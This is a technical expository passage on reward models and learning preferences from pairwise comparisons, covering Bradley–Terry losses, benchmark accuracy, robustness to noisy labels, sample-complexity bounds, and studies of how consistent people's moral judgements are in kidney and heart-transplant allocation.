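A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually build it from a language model, and train it on stored triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training loss:

log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred))),

where r is the model's score for the response, given the prompt. This is the logistic loss with r(preferred) − r(rejected) in place of w · d.

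Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network removes the convexity. This happens even in a tiny network whose score is u · v · x, where x is a single feature and u and v are parameters. For one comparison in which the preferred item's x is higher by 1, the loss is 0.02 at both (u, v) = (2, 2) and (−2, −2), but 0.69 halfway between them, at (0, 0). A convex function can't rise between two equally low points. Ben-David and colleagues remark that linear predictors with convex losses are essentially the only combination that gives a convex problem. Their guarantee of (B + 1)ν extends to any class of models, with B now limiting the size of the score differences, but it applies to the true minimum, which a network's training may never reach.

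Developers can restore convexity by freezing the network and training only a linear last layer on the features it computes. Pukdee and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. The four models were between 74.0 and 82.2 per cent accurate on a common test set. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with people's judgements only indirectly.

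Losing convexity matters less for fitting the data than it might seem, because a large enough network can give almost any finite list of distinct responses arbitrary scores. It can therefore reproduce nearly any set of comparisons that has no cycles. If each prompt has only two responses and one judgement, there are no cycles.

A single score per response still cannot represent a cycle of preferences. On a cycle of three responses, the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each side of every pair, even if people answered the same way every time. Minimising disagreement also remains as hard as before, because a flexible network can produce any ranking.

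A network that fits its data exactly has another weakness. The logistic loss keeps falling as score differences grow, so training pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that small errors near these extremes can greatly change the predictions for other pairs. Suppose x beats z with probability 0.99 and z beats y with probability 0.02. Two training runs miss the first probability by 1 per cent in opposite directions, learning 0.9999 and 0.9801. The probability that x beats y is then 0.995 in one model and 0.50 in the other. The paper prints the higher figure as 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.

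Whether a Bradley–Terry score suits the data depends partly on how developers produce the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the score is suitable if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. The right score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as the preferred response to how often it appears as the rejected one. If someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong.

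### How often reward models agree with people

The usual test gives a reward model pairs from outside its training data and counts how often it scores the better response higher. Guessing would score 50 per cent on *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used test of this kind. The results depend heavily on what the test counts as better.

*RewardBench 2* measures accuracy on 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, the model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The best model in its results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1 per cent over six areas. It reaches 96.7 per cent on safety but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". If the three comparisons for each of those prompts were independent, the model would be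 ranking about 87 per cent of pairs correctly.

Agreement with people's preferences is lower. *DualEval* (2026) took prompts for which people had already chosen between two responses, left out the ties, and scored the same pairs with two reward models, one proprietary and one public:

| Prompts | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
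| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

These samples are small, and with 120 pairs a figure of 87.5 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points. Still, on generic prompts the public model is much closer to chance than to full agreement.

Better data seem to help more than a different loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 26 million pairs using only the logistic loss. On a benchmark of real human preferences, earlier open models scored between 59 and 64 per cent. The new model built on Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 per cent, and two other new models of the same size scored 77.3 and 79.8 per cent. The paper also compares an older 27-billion-parameter model with several published variants that used modified losses. None of the variants beat the original on average, though Liu and colleagues warn that this may not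 hold for other models.

The 26 million pairs came from a collection of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data with the help of search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs by following those examples. For the rest, the method kept a stored judgement without further checks if a reward model already agreed with it confidently enough. This is a rough way of deciding which judgements to give up before the final fit begins. It makes the data easier to fit, but it may also remove sound judgements that the earlier reward model had failed to learn.

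Scores fall again when preferences differ from person to person. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases in which different prompts called for different preferences. The best model picked the right response from a set of candidates 49.27 per cent of the time. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests the preferences of individual users, no model scored above 76 per cent in any subject area.

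### Tolerating false comparisons

The logistic loss on a single comparison has no upper limit, so false answers can badly distort the fitted model. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that wrong answers in 10 per cent of comparisons reduced the performance of PEBBLE, a standard method for learning rewards from preferences, by 20 per cent. Some methods train a second network to filter out suspicious answers. Others blend comparisons, which can spread an error to the blended data.

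Hypothesis-space batch cutting goes back to counting. It keeps a set of candidate reward models, collects comparisons in batches, usually of ten, and counts how many in each batch each candidate reproduces. If all the answers were reliable, the method could discard every candidate that didn't reproduce all ten. To allow for up to two false answers, it keeps candidates that reproduce at least eight. The true reward model reproduces all the correct answers, so it survives if no batch has more false answers than the method allows for.

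The size of a difference does not affect the vote. In the example with three differences of +1 and one of −10, if all four are in one batch and one false answer is allowed, the method keeps every positive weight, which gets three votes, and discards every negative weight, which gets one.

The surviving candidates are hard to find when the reward model is a neural network. Xie and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve, search from several starting points, and then check the results against the real votes. The smoothed problem isn't convex, so the search may miss some surviving candidates. The voting rule protects the true model from elimination, but that doesn't guarantee the search will find it.

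They tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with a computer program that answered according to the true reward and then reversed a random selection of answers in each batch. The baseline used PEBBLE's way of learning rewards. The table shows the true reward that each method earned on three of the tasks, averaged over five runs:

| Task | With the true reward | Baseline, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | Baseline, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
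|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

When 30 per cent of the answers were false, the baseline lost about 70 per cent of its reward on the pole task, and batch cutting lost about 19 per cent.

Xie and colleagues set the new method's allowance to the actual rate of false answers, which gave it an advantage. In a separate walking test with 20 per cent false answers, an allowance of 30 per cent did little harm, but having no allowance made the results much worse. Real errors also aren't spread evenly over batches. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, about a third of batches of ten would contain three or more false answers. With an allowance of two, a single such batch would permanently eliminate the true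 reward model.

The method also selects pairs on which the surviving candidates disagree and collects comparisons of them. The voting rule would work on stored comparisons too, but a learner with a fixed data set can't request comparisons of the pairs that would best separate the surviving candidates.

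## Does a model that fits the data predict new choices or recover the weights?

A linear model that fits enough comparisons will usually predict new ones from the same source. Its weights may still be far from the person's own, because very different weights can produce the same choice for every pair in the data.

### One ranking, many weights

The donor's first three judgements, A over B, C over A and D over C, require w₂ to be between 1/3 and 1/2 of w₁. If the weights add up to 1, the weight on fairness is between 25 and 33 per cent. A donor deciding between 30 and 40 per cent can therefore rule out 40, but these judgements don't narrow the range any further.

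Every fit ranks the five original programmes in the same order, but not F = (0, 5) and G = (2, 0). F ranks above G if fairness has more than 2/7 of the weight, about 28.6 per cent, and below G if it has less. The perceptron's weights (5, 2) tie the two programmes, the maximum-margin weights (3.5, 1.5) rank F higher, and the weights (10, 3.5), which fit the three judgements just as well, rank G higher.

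*PREF-XAI* (2026), which fits weights to a person's ranking of rules that explain a machine-learning model, warns that a single arbitrary fit may not represent the person reliably. It tests two less arbitrary choices: a maximum-margin fit and the average of 10,000 randomly sampled fits. But the result of sampling depends on the scale we sample on, even when the donor's judgements stay the same. If we draw fairness's share of the total weight evenly from its range, 57 per cent of the fits favour F, compared with 50 per cent if we draw the ratio w₁/w₂ evenly from its range of 2 to 3.

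### How many comparisons does prediction need?

Suppose that the recorded comparisons and the new ones come independently from the same source, and that the donor's answers follow a linear model without error. Ge and colleagues prove that prediction is then efficiently learnable. With m features, the number of comparisons needed for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

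(m + log(1/δ)) / ε.

This leaves out the constants, but for the maximum-margin method we can derive a bound that includes them. A model fixed in advance with an error rate above 5 per cent has less than a 0.004 per cent chance of matching all 200 comparisons. This calculation doesn't apply directly to the learner's model, because the learner chose it from infinitely many candidates for fitting those comparisons.

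The maximum-margin method effectively has a finite number of candidates. However many comparisons there are, some m of them determine the weights, and deleting all the others would leave the weights unchanged. (The shortest weights are a non-negative combination of difference vectors whose weighted sums are exactly 1, and Carathéodory's theorem reduces the combination to at most m vectors.) For any set of m comparisons, the other N − m act as a fresh test of the weights that the set produces. Weights with an error rate above ε pass the test with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ. Adding up over all the possible sets, the probability that the fitted model's error rate exceeds ε is at most

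C(N, m) × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ,

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m comparisons out of N.

With ten features, ε = 0.05 and 1,150 comparisons, the probability that the error rate exceeds ε is at most 4.3 per cent. So 1,150 comparisons are enough for an error rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Twenty features require about twice as many. For the donor's three judgements and two features, the same calculation guarantees only an error rate below about 98 per cent.

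When no exact fit exists, the linear model with the fewest disagreements still predicts nearly as well as the best linear model, given enough data. Suppose every linear model's disagreement rate on the data is within 2 percentage points of its error rate on new comparisons. If the best model gets 10 per cent of new comparisons wrong, it disagrees with at most 12 per cent of the data. The minimum-disagreement model disagrees with no more than that, so it gets at most 14 per cent of new comparisons wrong.

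A large enough sample makes this assumption true with high probability. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than t to 2e^(−2Nt²). Linear models can answer N comparisons in only a limited number of ways. By Cover's count, that number grows like Nᵐ⁻¹, and the exponential eventually shrinks faster than this number grows. A full proof must also cover models that agree on the data but differ on new comparisons. The number of comparisons needed is then of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε², where ε is now the permitted excess over the best model's error rate. Halving this excess takes about four times as many comparisons.

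The number of comparisons needed therefore grows only polynomially, even for inconsistent data. Finding the minimum-disagreement model is harder, and more data only add regions to search. If Daniely's assumption about random parity equations holds, using another kind of rule doesn't avoid the difficulty either, even though the data contain enough information.

### When the answers are almost coin tosses

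Ge and colleagues study recorded answers that contain random mistakes, and they count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the donor's true preference. They prove that no learner can predict efficiently for every source of pairs if the probability of a mistake rises continuously to 1/2 as the difference in scores shrinks to zero. The probability behaves this way in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic distribution, and in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution.

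The counterexample is a source that produces only one pair, with almost equal scores. If the scores differ by 0.01, a Bradley–Terry donor gives the right answer 50.25 per cent of the time. The learner needs about 108,000 answers for the majority to have a 95 per cent chance of being right, and about a hundred times as many if the difference is 0.001. Since the scores can always be closer, no fixed number of answers is enough for every source. A learner that gets this pair wrong has an error rate of 100 per cent, because the source produces no other pair.

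This depends on a strict way of counting errors. If we instead tested the learner on the donor's next answer, it would predict correctly 49.75 per cent of the time with the wrong order and 50.25 per cent with the right one, so the mistake would lower its accuracy by half a percentage point. Getting the order wrong usually matters least to the donor when the options are nearly tied.

Efficient prediction becomes possible again if near ties are rare enough. Ge and colleagues use the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits the share of pairs that the donor gets wrong with probability at least 1/2 − t. For some constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1, this share must be at most

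A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake is within 0.01 of 1/2 only if the two scores differ by about 0.04 or less. If the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 4 per cent of pairs are that close. Narrowing the 0.01 margin reduces this share in proportion.

Ge and colleagues restrict the features so that near ties are rare. The features must vary equally in every direction, and extreme values must be exponentially rare. In any three dimensions, the probability density must have an upper limit everywhere and a positive lower limit near the centre. An existing algorithm for half-spaces then predicts the true preferences from polynomially many comparisons, though the exponent grows like 1/α. These conditions exclude many ordinary data sets, such as those with yes-or-no features, which have no density because they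 take only separate values.

### Recovering the weights

Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate weights, even if the donor never makes a mistake. Ge and colleagues prove this with a source of pairs in which one alternative is better on every feature. Suppose one programme in each pair both helps more people and is fairer, and weights can't be negative. A donor who cares only about people helped then gives the same answers as one who cares only about fairness. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. The learner can easily predict choices between new pairs from the same source, but would have no basis for predicting a choice between a programme that helps more people and one that is fairer.

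Surprisingly, mistakes can help here. Suppose a Bradley–Terry donor with weights (0.7, 0.3) repeatedly judges two pairs, whose difference vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The score differences are 1.7 and 1.3, so the donor picks the better programme 84.6 per cent of the time in the first pair and 78.6 per cent in the second. With enough answers, the learner can work backwards from these rates to the score differences and solve

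2w₁ + w₂ = 1.7 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.3,

which gives the correct weights. If the donor had made no mistakes, both rates would have been 100 per cent and the equations would not have been available.

Recovering the weights requires knowing how mistakes depend on the scores. Suppose a different donor always knows which programme is better but presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. Both rates are then 90 per cent, which corresponds to two score differences of 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. Solving the equations gives two equal weights of about 0.73, whatever the donor values. The fit reproduces both rates exactly, so comparing it with them does not reveal the error.

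Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a positive result for linear scores when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Let w\* be the true weights and ŵ the weights that make the N recorded answers most probable. As Ge and colleagues restate the result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of ((ŵ − w\*) · d)²) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / N),

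where the average is over the difference vectors in the data and C is a constant. Ge and colleagues extend it to other noise models in which the logarithm of the probability of a choice is a sufficiently curved function of the score difference.

The left side measures errors in the score differences of recorded pairs, not in the weights. If every difference vector is (1, 1), raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no score difference, so the data give information only about the sum of the weights. Bounding the error in the weights requires difference vectors that span the weight space. The standard measure of how well they do so is λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ddᵀ over the data. It equals the smallest average of (v · d)² over all vectors v of length 1. The distance between ŵ and w\* is at most 1/√λ times the left side of the inequality.

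If half of the difference vectors are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), λ is 1. If the second half are (1.1, 0.9) instead, λ is about 0.005, and the same guarantee for the weights requires about 200 times as many comparisons. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) similarly finds that the smallest eigenvalue of its information matrix affects how quickly errors shrink in the estimated utilities of lottery outcomes.

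The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. The pairs with difference vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are well spread, with λ = 0.5, so only the absence of mistakes made the weights impossible to recover. The single near-tied pair is also consistent with the inequality, because a learner can estimate that pair's score difference to within 0.02 without determining its sign.

An inaccurate weight can do more damage when a program searches for high-scoring options than when it ranks ordinary pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on fitted weights can perform badly even when those weights converge to the true ones. A pessimistic method, which uses the low end of each action's plausible scores, does better if the data cover the relevant alternatives well enough.

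### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

The results so far assume that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues instead start from the comparisons and ask when scores can represent them. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences if and only if, for each prompt, every response y can be given a positive number h(y) such that the number of times y beats y′, divided by the number of times y′ beats y, equals h(y)/h(y′) for every pair that people compare. So if H beats J twice as often as it loses to J, and J beats L three times as often as it loses to L, then H must beat L six times as often as it loses to L.

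If preferred and rejected responses come from independent sources, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues also prove, as a partial converse, that any preferences the model can represent could have come from two such sources. The actual sources may still have been dependent, so dependence is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

If the condition holds and the class contains suitable scores, minimising the logistic loss over unlimited data recovers the correct probability for essentially every pair that people compare, but guarantees nothing about pairs they never compare. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that control accuracy when data are limited. The margin is here the true difference in scores between two responses, and what they call connectivity measures how informative the recorded comparisons are about the test responses.

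The connectivity is the smallest value of a ratio computed for every two models in the class. The numerator is the average squared gap between the two models' predicted score differences on the recorded pairs, and the denominator is the variance of the gap between their scores on the test responses. The connectivity is zero if two models agree on every recorded pair but differ on the test. For linear models, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, in line with Zhu and colleagues' result. If each alternative has its own score, the connectivity is zero whenever the alternatives fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

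Their accuracy bound combines the two quantities. A model orders a pair correctly if the error in its predicted score difference is smaller than the true difference. Suppose the average squared error is 0.01 and 90 per cent of test pairs have a true difference of at least 0.5. At most 0.01/0.5² = 4 per cent of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more, so the model orders at least 86 per cent of pairs correctly. Higher connectivity lowers the limit on the average squared error, and larger margins allow larger errors. The bound assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the class contains the true scores.

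In tests with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order. This improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. They also calculated both quantities for the four public data sets on which they had trained linear reward models:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
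|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The test responses came from UltraFeedback. The first two data sets focus on safety, which may explain why they are less informative about the test responses. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margin. Four data sets are too few to test an explanation with two variables. HH-RLHF scores higher than PKU-SafeRLHF on both variables but gives slightly lower accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance.

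### Predicting only when the fits agree

A learner can also decline to choose among the exact fits. In the cautious method of Gilbert and colleagues, the learner predicts that x is better than y only if every model under consideration agrees. For linear models, one linear programme tests this:

minimise w · (x − y) subject to w · d ≥ 1 for every difference vector d in the data.

If the minimum is positive, every exact fit ranks x above y. After the donor's first three judgements, this method predicts 20 of the 21 pairs among programmes A to G, all except F and G. If the donor's true model is linear and the three answers are correct, all 20 predictions are correct.

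More comparisons can only add predictions, as long as the class stays the same and still contains an exact fit. But when the donor also prefers E to B, no linear model fits, so Gilbert and colleagues add interactions between features. Among the models that fit, they keep those whose largest interaction involves the fewest features, then those with the fewest weights, and break remaining ties by the total size of the interactions. The method makes a prediction only if all the simplest models agree. Moving to a richer class can remove earlier predictions, because the added models may disagree.

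Minimising the size of the largest interaction takes polynomial time, but minimising the number of non-zero weights is NP-hard. For example, a donor might prefer each of several bundles of yes-or-no features to a programme with none. To fit these choices, every bundle must contain a feature or an interaction with a non-zero weight. Any interaction can be replaced with one of its features, since that feature is in every bundle that contains the interaction. The task is then to choose the fewest features that include at least one from every bundle. If each bundle has two features, this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The method therefore uses integer programming, even though an exact fit always exists.

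Gilbert and colleagues tested it on the film ratings of 50 people, with each film described by eight genres. They inferred a preference whenever someone had rated one film higher than another:

| Method | Pairs predicted | Correct predictions | Correct share of pairs with different ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
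| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 48% | 65% |

The middle column overstates how well the cautious method ranked films. It counts any prediction about two films with the same rating as incorrect, which penalises the methods that predict every pair. On pairs with different ratings, those methods made more correct predictions than the cautious method, which left some pairs unanswered. Most of the cautious method's advantage seems to come from avoiding pairs that the person had rated equally.

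On artificial data that a model with interactions could fit, the cautious method's predictions about unequally rated pairs were nearly always more than 85 per cent correct, and more accurate than those of the methods that predicted every pair. But the method treats every recorded preference as true, so a donor's mistake could lead it to add an interaction that the donor doesn't care about. Its predictions can also be wrong if the donor's true model isn't among the simplest ones.

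If a model predicts a pair only when all exact fits agree, the data determine its coverage, the share of pairs it predicts. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) describes a method that lets the user set a minimum coverage and then looks for the most accurate predictions that meet it. It also describes methods that apply a fixed penalty for each pair left unanswered. Both approaches give the user more control, but they predict some pairs on which exact fits disagree.

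### Ignorance and incomparability

Gilbert and colleagues point out that a missing prediction about F and G can mean either that the data are too sparse or that the donor ranks neither option above the other. A donor with definite weights might put fairness at 30 per cent and choose F. Another donor might judge by a set of weights that includes both (10, 4.5) and (10, 3.5), and so answer "neither".

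With enough varied comparisons, the first donor's answers narrow fairness's share towards 30 per cent. The second donor gives a strict answer only when both sets of weights agree, so no number of strict answers can rule out any share between 25.9 and 31.0 per cent. But a passive learner that finds a range like this can't tell whether the donor was undecided or nobody asked about the right pairs. An active learner could ask about F and G next, but a learner with fixed data needs a record of the pairs to which the donor answered "neither".

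## How well do people's value judgements fit such models?

People who judge many pairs rarely fit a single linear model exactly. In surveys about who should receive a kidney, participants gave a different answer from their usual one on difficult pairs up to about 20 per cent of the time. In a study of heart transplants, linear models fitted to each participant matched about three quarters of that person's further answers. Judgements pooled from several people can fit much worse, even if each person is perfectly consistent.

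### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. There were ten sessions of 60 comparisons each over two weeks. In the first study, each patient had four features: the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, how much they drank before diagnosis and their past serious crimes. The second study used five, including obesity and years on the waiting list. Many participants missed sessions, so the analysis covers only the 19 of 30 people in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second who answered at least 300 comparisons.

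Six pairs came up in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the pairs and chose the other three to divide opinion. A participant's stability on a pair is how often they gave their more frequent answer, so someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80 per cent.

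On the easy pairs, average stability was at least 99 per cent. On the three divisive pairs in the second study it was 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 per cent, so participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. The abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18 per cent across both studies. In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

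A model gives only one answer per pair, so these departures put a lower limit on any model's disagreement. If someone's stability on a pair is 86 per cent, every model disagrees with at least 14 per cent of their answers to it.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, a confirmation window let participants go back after each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of trials on any repeated pair. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one divisive pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

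Close calls better explain the inconsistent answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and found lower stability where the model gave the two patients similar scores. On the divisive pairs, the correlation between stability and the score difference was 0.43. The fit included the repeated pairs, so inconsistent answers would have pulled the two scores together. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found the same association when they fitted the models only to the pairs that were not repeated.

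This larger kidney study analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Eight features described each patient, and six pairs appeared twice per session. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split. Someone who answered six presentations of a pair by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer 34 per cent of the time on average, rather than 50, because that answer is whichever one the coin gave more often.

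### Noise or a change of view?

Stability does not depend on the order of the answers. Someone who chooses one patient five times and then the other five times has a stability of 50 per cent, and so does someone who alternates between the two, although the single switch looks much more like a change of view.

To look for such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on random pairs, adjusting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). When they split participants at the median on answer stability and on model stability, 147 people were stable on both, 153 on neither, and 104 on only one.

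People who were stable on both measures relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them. Those who were unstable on both kept using many features, and the importance of each feature in their fitted models shifted from session to session. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.

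The shifts in importance are weak evidence that people changed their minds. Each session's model depends on only 60 answers, so random answers would also make the fitted importance shift. The measure of change also adds up squared differences across sessions, so it can only grow. The network's error rate is stronger evidence. For the unstable group, it rose as more questions passed since training, in three of the four sessions on which the researchers trained the network. Constant noise would have left the error rate flat.

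Even a real change is hard to interpret. People who come to rely on fewer features may be tired, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what matters to them, which would favour the later answers. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone don't show why people's answers changed, and that learning their preferences also requires their explanations.

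Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, who each talked through three comparisons between kidney patients. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and signs on two or more comparisons in 8 of them. This test can overcount indecision, since someone can hedge aloud and still have a firm preference.

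### A linear model of heart-transplant judgements

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of whole allocation systems instead of comparing individual patients. Each option listed six outcomes: life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

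The researchers assumed that each participant's judgements followed a linear model with non-negative weights. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers and stopped when it had estimated the weights closely enough. The number of questions averaged 40 and ranged from 17 to 74. Each participant then judged ten more randomly chosen pairs as a test.

The fitted models matched 75.8 per cent of the test answers. This figure treats "too close to call" as an exact tie, which a fitted model will almost never predict. Without the 12 "too close to call" answers, the figure is 80.0 per cent. It rises to 93.6 per cent if we also count an answer as matched when the model favours the other option by no more than 0.1, so about two thirds of the errors on the remaining answers were on pairs with scores that close. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.1 isn't negligible. Errors in the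 estimated weights may also explain some of the misses.

A linear model would also mispredict some answers if a person's rule isn't a weighted sum. To look for such rules, Zilberstein and colleagues took the 13 participants who had supplied written explanations and gave their answers and explanations to three language models. The linear models correctly predicted 82.3 per cent of these participants' test answers, and the best language-model method predicted 79.2 per cent. The difference is four answers out of 130, too small to show which is better. The language models detected no non-linear rule, though they could have missed one.

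An error rate of 20 per cent is not far above the rate at which participants in the kidney study contradicted themselves on hard pairs, so inconsistency could explain much of the misfit. But the two tasks are different, and the heart study's test pairs were new, so they can't be used to measure how consistent its participants were.

### What a disagreement can mean

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, list three assumptions that can fail when a learner fits moral judgements: the person's preferences are stable, the model class suits them, and the answers contain little noise. They also distinguish noise in the answers, which is worst on close pairs, from noise in the preferences, where the person's weights vary from one question to the next. In their simulations, a method that chose its own questions worked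 well with noisy answers, but it lost its advantage over random questions when the weights varied a lot or when the simulated person used a very different kind of rule from the model's.

A count of disagreements doesn't separate these causes. In the donor's original four comparisons, giving up either E over B or D over C makes a linear fit possible. Any of the following could have produced the data:

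| Cause | What happened | A suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The donor preferred B to E but pressed the wrong button | Discard E over B |
| Changed mind | The donor judged E and B last, after coming to care more about fairness | Discard D over C as out of date |
| A rule that isn't a weighted sum | The donor likes programmes that concentrate on one goal | Keep all four and add an interaction |
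| Unresolved conflict | The donor was torn over D and C, and over E and B, but had to pick | Change both judgements to "neither" |

Every row has the same recorded judgements, so the minimum-disagreement problem has the same solutions in each, but only one repair suits what actually happened.

Repeating the questions would help to tell the causes apart. A slip should not recur, a new view should persist, and a liking for concentrated programmes should produce the same four answers every time. A donor who is torn may give varying answers. But a fixed dataset that contains each pair only once provides none of this evidence.

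Keswani and colleagues mention methods designed for particular causes of inconsistent answers. Some give recent answers more weight, which suits a change of view, and others tolerate random errors, which suits slips. Using the wrong method can do harm. For example, if participants were getting tired, giving recent answers more weight would favour their worst answers.

### Several priorities in one person

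Flanigan and Si model a person who has several priorities and can't always trade one off against another. In the simplest version, each priority concerns one feature. To compare x with y, the person adds up the weighted advantages of x and, separately, the weighted advantages of y. An ordinary linear model uses only the difference between these two totals, but here their sum matters too:

- If the sum is below one threshold, the person is indifferent, because nothing important is at stake.
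- If the sum is large enough but the difference is less than a certain fraction of it, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with the larger total.

If both thresholds are zero, only strict preferences remain, and adding logistic noise gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with linear scores.

Suppose the donor's weights are (10, 9) and the conflict threshold is 0.3:

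| Pair | Advantages of the first | Advantages of the second | Difference divided by sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 20 | 9 | 0.38 | Prefers A |
| C or A | 27 | 10 | 0.46 | Prefers C |
| D or C | 20 | 36 | −0.29 | Conflict |
| E or B | 9 | 10 | −0.05 | Conflict |

If the donor has to answer even when in conflict, and decides by tossing a coin, there is a one-in-four chance of getting D over C and E over B, as in the data. The donor's true weights then contradict two judgements, while some other weights contradict only one, so minimising disagreement rules out the true weights. The true weight on fairness is 47 per cent, but every model with a single disagreement puts it at either 25 to 33 per cent or 50 to 67 per cent.

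Even an exact fit can miss a priority that concerns the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose the donor awards two grants, each to the north or the south, and gives 90 per cent of the weight to sharing them equally and 10 per cent to helping the north. When the donor is asked only about the first grant, sending it north promotes equality if the second goes south and harms it if the second goes north. If the donor considers both equally likely, the effects on equality cancel out, so the donor answers "north". The same reasoning gives "north" for the second grant, so a model that fits both answers sends both grants north.

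A model that always ranks the north higher fits both answers exactly and assigns both grants to the north. By the donor's own standards, that outcome scores 0.10 out of 1, while sharing the grants scores 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this on every question, no number of such comparisons can reveal its weight. Other priorities of this kind cancel out only partly and can produce cycles, so apparent inconsistency may come from questions that are too narrow.

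### What forced answers distort

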